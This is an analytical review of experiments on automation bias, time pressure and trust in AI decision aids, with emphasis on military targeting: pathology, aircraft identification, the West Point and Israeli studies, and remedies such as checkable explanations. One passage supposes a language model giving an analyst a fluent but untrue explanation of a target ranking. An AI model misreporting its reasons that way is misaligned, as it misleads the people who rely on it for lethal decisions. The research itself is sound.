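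Early experiments with military tasks gave mixed results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Under time pressure, participants depended more on the aid, and this improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied people matching missiles to missions. Participants used the automation more often when time was short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

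Time pressure can even correct algorithm aversion. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have done alone.

Results from screening tasks are less encouraging. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were right 90.4 per cent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high pressure. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure in a simulated medical search. However, people who had both the aid and a tight time limit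 searched the images less, which would matter if the aid were wrong.

The most relevant test with professionals comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with estimates from a real AI program, which was very accurate on only about half of the images. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

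In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate. The countdown did not make the harmful changes more frequent, since 19 of the 38 happened with it and 19 without it. But the experts' errors in those 38 cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19.

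With so few cases, neither comparison is conclusive. The experts also never repeated their estimates without the AI, so some of the 38 may have been ordinary changes of mind. The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not the chance that an expert will accept wrong advice.

The evidence that the countdown increased reliance is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by dividing the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) and calculated that the AI had almost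 as much influence on the final answers as the experts' own first estimates, and more influence under time pressure than without it. Giving good independent advice about half the weight is generally sensible, so a score near 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern with 129 people recruited online. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own. They did so on 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8 per cent after ten. This was partly because people made more mistakes when they had only two seconds, so their first answers disagreed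 with the system's more often.

When the system was wrong, its answer lowered people's accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second condition and by 31 per cent in the ten-second condition. This difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People also relied on the system too little. With its help, their overall accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent, but they would have reached 92.3 per cent by always following it.

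In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

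The experiment on time pressure had 485 participants, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The first two rows below count only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

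People followed wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and the time limit did not increase that rate, although it made people much worse at solving puzzles by themselves. The limit may also have reduced how often they followed correct answers, perhaps because some ran out of time. It had no statistically reliable effect on how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

When Shaw and Nave combined this experiment with two others, time pressure did seem to matter. It roughly tripled the odds that people followed the chatbot's wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost no effect to a tenfold increase. Most of the change came from people who rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one. The share who followed the chatbot rose by only about four percentage points, to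 80 per cent. This matters for targeting because an officer who doubts a recommendation can often refuse to attack without finding a better answer.

These experiments disagree partly because their designs differ. The people matching faces could no longer see the photographs when the system's answer appeared, so they could not have checked it even with more time. The pathologists could compare the AI's estimate with the tissue in front of them. In the puzzle experiment, consulting the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that time pressure often makes people give more weight to advice. They are much weaker evidence that it makes people accept more wrong advice, mainly because most of the experiments included too few errors to tell.

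### Experts and real stakes

Many participants in these experiments were students or paid online workers, who lose very little by being wrong. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks and software, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

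Expertise does not fully protect people from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong computer advice increased the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. In their own experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

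Higher stakes may also make people more careful. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. But the feedback may have mattered as much as the money, and commanders rarely get it so quickly.

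No laboratory can reproduce the pressure of a decision that may kill people. That risk gives an officer a much stronger reason to check the aid's advice than a student solving a puzzle in an experiment has. But she may also be exhausted, have several other tasks and have used the system for months without seeing it fail, while most laboratory volunteers use an aid for an hour or two. The experiments show that an aid can cause people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but they cannot predict how often a trained staff will make such mistakes in a war. Experiments with cadets and soldiers come closer, because the participants at least have military training.

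## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Researchers have begun to test how much people defer to AI on military tasks, in a few cases with military participants. The largest of these experiments used a task that civilians could learn in minutes, so researchers could later give it to cadets and compare the two groups.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from a military aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten main rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and the researchers hid part of the aircraft.

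After participants gave their first answer, a supposed team member usually suggested an answer, and participants could then keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its suggestion was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no suggestion and could not change their answer.

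Because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, the researchers could tell when the advice had changed someone's mind. Most records of real targeting decisions don't show whether an analyst who approved a target recommended by the software would have picked it anyway.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's use of the AI to depend on how much they knew about AI in general. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of "AI background". People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust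 AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more are aware of its limits.

The explanation is plausible, but these percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a person who changes more often is not necessarily more biased. A more useful result comes from the people who had done badly in practice. About half of the changes they made after AI advice were improvements at the lowest levels of AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent at the highest. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at judging when to listen to it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

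The participants were also poor at identifying aircraft. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer, and people with lower practice scores did change their answers more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

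It is also hard to say how much participants should have relied on the AI. Its suggestions were right only about half the time, so they were worthless as evidence, and ideally participants would have ignored them. But participants knew only what they had been told about the AI's testing. Someone who was guessing and had heard that the AI was extensively tested would have been sensible to follow it nearly every time. Participants relied on the AI too much given its actual accuracy, but far too little given what they had been told.

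People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and most often when that adviser was a human analyst. But people whose general trust in AI was below average took little notice of how well tested the algorithm was. If officers react the same way, a briefing on a system's test results may have little effect on those who already distrust AI.

### West Point cadets and civilians

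Horowitz and Kahn's next study casts doubt on their argument that civilians were suitable for this experiment because there was no reason to expect the people who identify aircraft for the armed forces to behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

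The study recorded automation bias when a participant changed their first answer to follow a wrong suggestion from the AI. It used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the suggestion themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
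| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of percentages describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The lower figures divide the mistakes by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher figures come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the participants. They are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people accept a bad recommendation. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

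Even the higher figures include rounds in which participants could not have been misled, because their first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice. If participants were as accurate in the rounds with wrong advice as in practice, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 77 per cent of those rounds, and civilians in about 52 per cent. The cadets would then have abandoned roughly 11 per cent of their correct answers, and the civilians 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they show how much a rate of automation bias can depend on which cases the researcher counts.

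The cadets' better practice scores could also explain much of the gap. Suppose both groups believed the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If it disagreed with a civilian who was right 52 per cent of the time, the AI would have about a 79 per cent chance of being right. If it disagreed with a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time, that chance would be only 54 per cent. A cadet and a civilian with the same attitude to AI should therefore respond differently to the same suggestion, because the cadet's own answer is more likely to be right.

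Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the difference between the groups remained. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. A cadet who can identify 77 per cent of aircraft will get all five right about a quarter of the time, and will quite often get only three. Adjusting for such a score probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is sound for identifying aircraft, but the experiment also measured how people respond to advice from an AI, and three years of using chatbots that are sometimes wrong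 could have affected that. The cadets scored much higher on the AI background index, and Kahn and colleagues accept that the later date explains part of this difference.

All the cadets were at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also mostly men and more likely to study science or engineering. The course director invited 529 cadets by email and offered a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The civilians scored barely better than chance in practice, even though they had a printed guide and no time limit, which suggests that many of them were not trying very hard.

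The cadets' attitudes fit the idea that they were more discriminating than the civilians. They were more likely to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned towards agreeing. In the main rounds, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested as when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. A commander would want staff to consider a source's reliability first, as the cadets did, before considering whether it is an AI or a human.

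The experiment compared people who had chosen a military education with people who had not, and it included no training. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the groups, but Defense One (2026) reported the study as reassuring news that cadets can be trained to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. To test whether they can, researchers would have to assign some cadets to a course on AI and others to wait, and then test both groups.

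The task could not measure errors of omission either, because participants always knew there was an aircraft to identify and could not revise their answer when the adviser was silent.

### What the "aversion" figures count

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If this were right, armed forces would have more reason to worry about officers ignoring good software than following bad software.

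But the figures probably include people who agreed with the AI from the beginning. The percentages correspond to 229 of 516 rounds for the cadets and 718 of 1,592 for the civilians. Those totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which the design would have supplied AI advice, right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four-ninths of the conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560.

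About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would therefore have had correct advice. Cadets could reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong, so 229 genuine rejections would require wrong first answers in almost nine out of ten of these rounds. Random guessing would have been wrong only half the time, and the cadets had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice. The civilians' figure would require an equally improbable failure rate.

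The most likely explanation is that the study counted everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer as averse to algorithms. Most of these people had no reason to change it. They would include a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records only a failure to switch and cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but they do not mention people who already agreed with the AI. To measure aversion properly, they would need to count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Some participants surely did refuse good corrections in those rounds, but the 44 and 45 per cent figures do not show how many. Nor do the figures support the claim that aversion was more common than bias, or that the two groups were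 equally averse. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often still holds because it does not depend on this measure.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The best evidence that soldiers distrust targeting software comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants considered possible strikes using intelligence from either the replica or human intelligence officers.

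Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans than when it came from machines, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). The difference was especially clear when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to a reader's comment under *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the second experiment's scenarios included three pieces of source data about each target.

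This is a much more realistic test than identifying aircraft. The participants belonged to an armed force that uses such systems, the screen resembled one that soldiers work with, and they had to decide whether to attack. The sample was also more than eight times as large as the West Point sample.

It makes sense that expected civilian harm would make the difference larger. An officer who approves a strike that may kill a family will want someone to answer for the intelligence. She can ask an intelligence officer how he knows that the target is in the building, and he shares the blame if he is wrong. She can't blame a program in the same way. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the University of Haifa plan for the research, lists gaps in accountability as one reason people might prefer human sources. It also lists reasons they might defer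 to AI, which can seem objective and efficient.

According to the same reader's comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy were more likely to approve strikes. If this second-hand account of the paper's tables is accurate, it matters who approves a target as well as who or what proposed it.

### Whether a lower approval rate shows better checking

Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. If soldiers deferred to AI because it is AI, they should have approved more strikes when the intelligence came from the system, but they approved fewer. The researchers argue that legal and ethical writers often assume people will defer to a machine's recommendations until human judgement is little more than a formality. Shereshevsky adds that these writers have largely ignored research showing that people often avoid relying on algorithms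 when the stakes are high. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The experiment is good evidence that the label "AI" alone does not make soldiers approve a strike. It is much weaker evidence about whether they catch wrong recommendations, because an approval rate counts approvals of right and wrong recommendations alike.

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. One officer approves 60 of them, but would have approved 75 if an intelligence officer had recommended the same 100. She distrusts the software but can't tell which recommendations are wrong, so on average she approves six of the 10 wrong targets. Another officer examines each file and approves all 90 correct targets and one wrong one. If an experiment compared only their approval rates, the first officer would seem sceptical and the second deferential, although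 the second made far fewer mistakes.

To measure how often participants miss errors, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew were wrong, give participants a way to discover the errors, and count how many bad strikes the participants approved. They would also need to compare this with how participants handled equally wrong recommendations from people. Soldiers might accept both human and machine intelligence without checking it, even if they accept the human kind a little more often.

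Whether the result is algorithm aversion also depends on how reliable the system and the human officers were. Approving fewer of the software's strikes was sensible if the participants had good reason to think that it made more mistakes than the officers. If the two were equally reliable, the preference for humans was a bias, though it might lead a force to hold back from attacks on civilians as well as on fighters.

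Participants in the experiment were told where the intelligence came from, but a commander who sees only a brief may not know. If the brief appears to come from an intelligence officer, her distrust of AI will not make her more careful. The results even suggest that she would be more willing to approve the target than if she knew AI had contributed. Distrust of AI therefore protects civilians only if the brief shows what the AI contributed.

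People may also behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, as another of Schneier's readers suggested. A soldier in an experiment has reason to appear thoughtful about civilian deaths and faces no enemy if he takes too long. Press reports from Gaza describe officers approving the output of a real system within seconds. The experiment's results and the press reports could both be accurate, because the experiment measured how soldiers judge a few unfamiliar cases, while the reports concern people processing targets in bulk.

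The added information made participants as willing to approve the system's strikes as a human's, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. That would be an improvement if the recommendations were good and participants could see why. But if the extra details only made the system look more credible, they could also have increased approval of bad strikes.

### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

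*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment that came closer to measuring mistakes. In it, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched video clips of about 20 seconds on a computer and aimed a remote weapon with a mouse. They were to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

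In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin and approached a soldier while carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers left some clips unaltered and added boxes and labels to others, like those of an object-recognition program. These were sometimes wrong. Each trainee saw 12 clips, and the researchers recorded whether the trainee fired.

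Trainees were about as likely to make the right decision with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues conclude that both optimists and pessimists about military AI may be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

The object the person carried mattered much more. In the cabin clips, trainees were far less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera rather than a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees watching the clearer video chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person had a camera, meaning that most of them shot someone who posed no threat. A correct label could have warned them, but it doesn't seem to have helped.

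The trainees may have been right to ignore the labels, so their behavior was not necessarily algorithm aversion. The experiment paired each scene equally often with a correct label and a wrong one, so the labels as a whole were no better than guesses. Dobos and colleagues had also told the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, and they suggest that this warning may have led some of them to disregard the labels. Another of their explanations is that people prefer what they can see for themselves, such as an object in a man's hands on a gunner's live picture.

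That explanation limits how far the result applies to targeting. People are probably better at resisting a label on a video than a conclusion they cannot check by eye, such as a score based on phone records.

The experiment also had only 81 trainees, so it could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points, which would matter greatly in a war with thousands of such decisions. Its result is best read as evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a label on a screen.

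### What American officers say about trust

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College describes his survey of officers' trust in AI. Each officer read nine scenarios involving AI-enhanced military technologies, then rated their trust in working with the machine. Lushenko randomly varied how the force used the technology, what resulted and how humans oversaw it, so he could estimate how much each feature affected trust.

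Lushenko found that the officers questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against an enemy of similar strength. Many of them were senior and older than the typical user of new technology, and he considered that this might incline them to distrust it. In related work on the use of AI in strategic deliberations, he found that officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, including what the AI would do and who would supervise it.

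These participants most resemble commanders, but the surveys measured what they said, not what they did. An officer can sincerely tell a researcher that she would trust a targeting system only under strict supervision, and still accept its fortieth recommendation of the night without opening the file. In the West Point experiment's statistical model of rounds with wrong advice, people's general trust in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed that advice, which is a reason to doubt that attitudes are a good guide to behavior.

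Lushenko's results are better evidence about whether officers will use AI than about whether they will check its output. They suggest that officers may refuse to adopt a system, or use it reluctantly, if they think nobody is supervising it properly. A force could then waste a good system, or find that its officers rely on it only when they are too busy to do anything else.

### Deference after hundreds of approvals

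The studies put their participants in very different situations from those in the older laboratory experiments, where students and professionals often followed faulty aids. This may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

| Study | Participants | Task | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Identify aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds | Changes of answer after advice |
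| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same task | Changes to a wrong answer |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject simulated strikes | Approval by source of intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire during short clips | Correct decisions with and without labels |
| Lushenko | American officers | Rate nine scenarios | Stated trust |

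None of the participants could kill anyone or lose a comrade in these experiments. The Israeli scenarios did ask people to think about civilian deaths, which probably encouraged caution. The cadets received course credit for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

The workload was also light. The cadets had only seconds for each aircraft but no other task, and the Australian gunners watched one clip at a time. In laboratory studies, complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks at once, as an officer approving targets during a battle usually does.

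The most important difference is repetition. Participants in the aircraft experiments saw ten aircraft, about nine of them with advice. The Australians saw 12 clips, and Lushenko's officers rated nine scenarios. An officer who approves 40 targets a day will have approved a thousand in less than a month, so a habit of deference has far more time to form. People who encounter a system for the first time, in a study about AI, are likely to be at their most alert.

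The aircraft and video experiments could not have produced this habit even if they had run longer, because their advice was wrong about half the time and never built up the good record that makes people stop checking. The aircraft experiment also gave participants feedback only during practice, so they could not have learned from the main rounds whether their adviser was any good. In the replica experiments, the Israeli participants judged scenarios for a study, and the results do not show how their checking changed as they gained confidence in the system. None of the five studies could detect deference that builds up over hundreds of approvals.

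An experiment could test whether officers become less vigilant as they use a system that is nearly always right. Suppose 100 officers each reviewed 500 of its recommendations while carrying out other duties. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take just over four hours. Researchers could plant two wrong recommendations among the first hundred and two that are equally hard to spot among the last hundred, giving the officers 200 chances in total to catch an early error and 200 to catch a late one. If they caught 160 early errors but only 120 late ones, that would be strong evidence that their vigilance had declined. To find out whether the machine or simply routine was the cause, researchers could give a second group recommendations from human analysts with the same record.

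Such an experiment would still involve people working alone. Kahn and colleagues recommend also testing teams, as well as mid-career sergeants and officers, who may react differently from cadets. They also point out that a force's procedures can cause over-reliance even if no individual is biased. If a headquarters orders its staff to treat every target above a certain score as confirmed, even a very sceptical lieutenant will have little opportunity to act on her doubts.

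## Whether explanations, training and procedures improve reliance

A remedy for automation bias works if it helps people reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, uses a similar definition, in which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Making officers trust a system less in general fails this test, because they would reject more correct target recommendations as well as more incorrect ones.

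Researchers therefore have to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements between a person and an AI into four outcomes: the person was right and held firm, was right and gave in, was wrong and accepted the correction, or was wrong and refused it. Most experiments don't measure all four. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that the most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong advice. By that measure, a remedy that only made people reject more advice, right or wrong, would appear to work.

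### Explanations that people can check

Showing users the reasons for a recommendation often just makes them more likely to agree with it, although a bad reason might expose a bad recommendation. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who received explanations in ordinary language accepted 74.6 per cent of correct advice, compared with 69.9 per cent for people without them. They corrected 37.7 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 40.0 per cent without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations therefore made them no better at spotting errors, but their overall score for using advice well rose because they accepted more of the correct advice.

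Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to make decisions more accurate. In one study they review, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists examined breast scans, some with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they studied the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The groups did not differ significantly overall, however. A heatmap on a drone picture could similarly lead an analyst to focus on a lorry and overlook the family beside it.

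Explanations can fail by being too simple or too complicated. According to the same review, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested an AI's advice about antidepressants on 220 psychiatrists and found that the simplest explanations were especially misleading when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues (2024) studied 1,403 people choosing job candidates and found that complex explanations took so much mental effort that people struggled to use them.

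Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, which may help explain these results. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking.

In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

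On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the highlighting accepted fewer wrong exits and got more answers right. But when the researchers gave the route as a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as with no explanation.

In another version of the display, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people used this version, and each probably saw three wrong suggestions. Even if people using it accepted 5 per cent of wrong suggestions on average, a test this small would still have about a one in ten chance of recording none.

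The highlighted route helped because people could check it against the maze without knowing how the AI had found it. A targeting system that detects a launch tube in a video frame could similarly show that frame beside a picture of a real launch tube. An analyst could compare the two in seconds. A paragraph citing six intelligence reports might contain much more information, but she would need half an hour to check it. There may be no quick way to check some evidence, such as a pattern in thousands of phone calls.

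A fluent explanation may also be untrue, because a language model's text need not match the calculation behind the recommendation. Suppose a system ranks a house first because of its owner's phone contacts. If an analyst asks why, a language model attached to the system might answer that lorries visited at night, because reports about arms stores often mention lorries. A developer could test this answer by removing the data about lorries and running the ranking again. If the house stayed first, the lorries would probably not be the reason. The analyst can check the video for lorries, but finding them would only confirm that they visited, not explain why the system chose the house.

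Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made the explanations in their maze experiments accurate, so the results do not show how people handle invented ones. *Black Box Warfare* does not settle the question for soldiers either, because its added information raised approval of the system's strikes but the study did not show whether participants caught more errors.

### Confidence scores and deciding first

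A confidence score could help an officer decide which recommendations to check, if the system is wrong more often when the score is low. There is little evidence that people use such scores well. Romeo and Conti mainly discuss them as something researchers have proposed.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a confidence message and three ways to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation, and others also saw its confidence level whenever it was unsure. The confidence message made no significant difference.

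Other participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

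Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have benefited less from correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

This remedy partly passes the test, because people's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and fell by about five where it was right. But with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same changes would reduce overall accuracy by two to three points. A force might accept that loss if a wrong strike did much more harm than a missed target.

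The three methods worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than having to wait. Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review compare the order more directly. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, in experiments with 80 and 160 participants. Those who saw the AI's assessment before deciding were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. However, when Cabitza and colleagues (2023) had 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists make diagnoses, the doctors were more accurate if they saw the AI's advice at the start, although wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their own opinion too firmly, or became too trusting after the AI had agreed with them.

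An analyst could write down what she sees in the drone video before the software shows its label. Her note would record her independent opinion, which approving the software's label does not do. This would not work for a search of a million phone records, because she cannot complete one before the software does.

### Practice on failures, and accountability

Armed forces can teach people about a system's mistakes before they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which 116 people used an AI application and saw either its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. An officer whose first training session showed only the system's failures might likewise distrust it even where it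 works well.

Training should probably concentrate on the kinds of case in which the system fails. An officer who knows that it mistakes flatbed lorries for launchers at dusk can tell when to ask for another picture, which she couldn't do if she knew only that it is wrong one time in ten. Dikmen and Burns (2022), whom the review also covers, found some support for this. In their experiment with 40 students, giving participants relevant knowledge about loans helped them rely less on an AI's incorrect predictions.

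General feedback seems less useful. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave 160 students feedback meant to correct their trust in a system that recommended how to manage unmanned vehicles, but it did not help them recognise bad recommendations. Professional skill helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that when an AI gave 27 radiologists wrong assessments of breast scans, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

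No published experiment seems to have tested such training on targeting officers, and the West Point study did not include a course.

Making people accountable takes fewer resources than training them, but the results are mixed. Romeo and Conti report that Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people select job candidates with help from an AI. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes made them check more, and more checking went with more accurate decisions. In some earlier experiments, however, people made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy. The results may differ because people who expect questions have a reason to prepare answers, whereas a reminder of responsibility, which commanders already know they have, does not change what happens after the decision.

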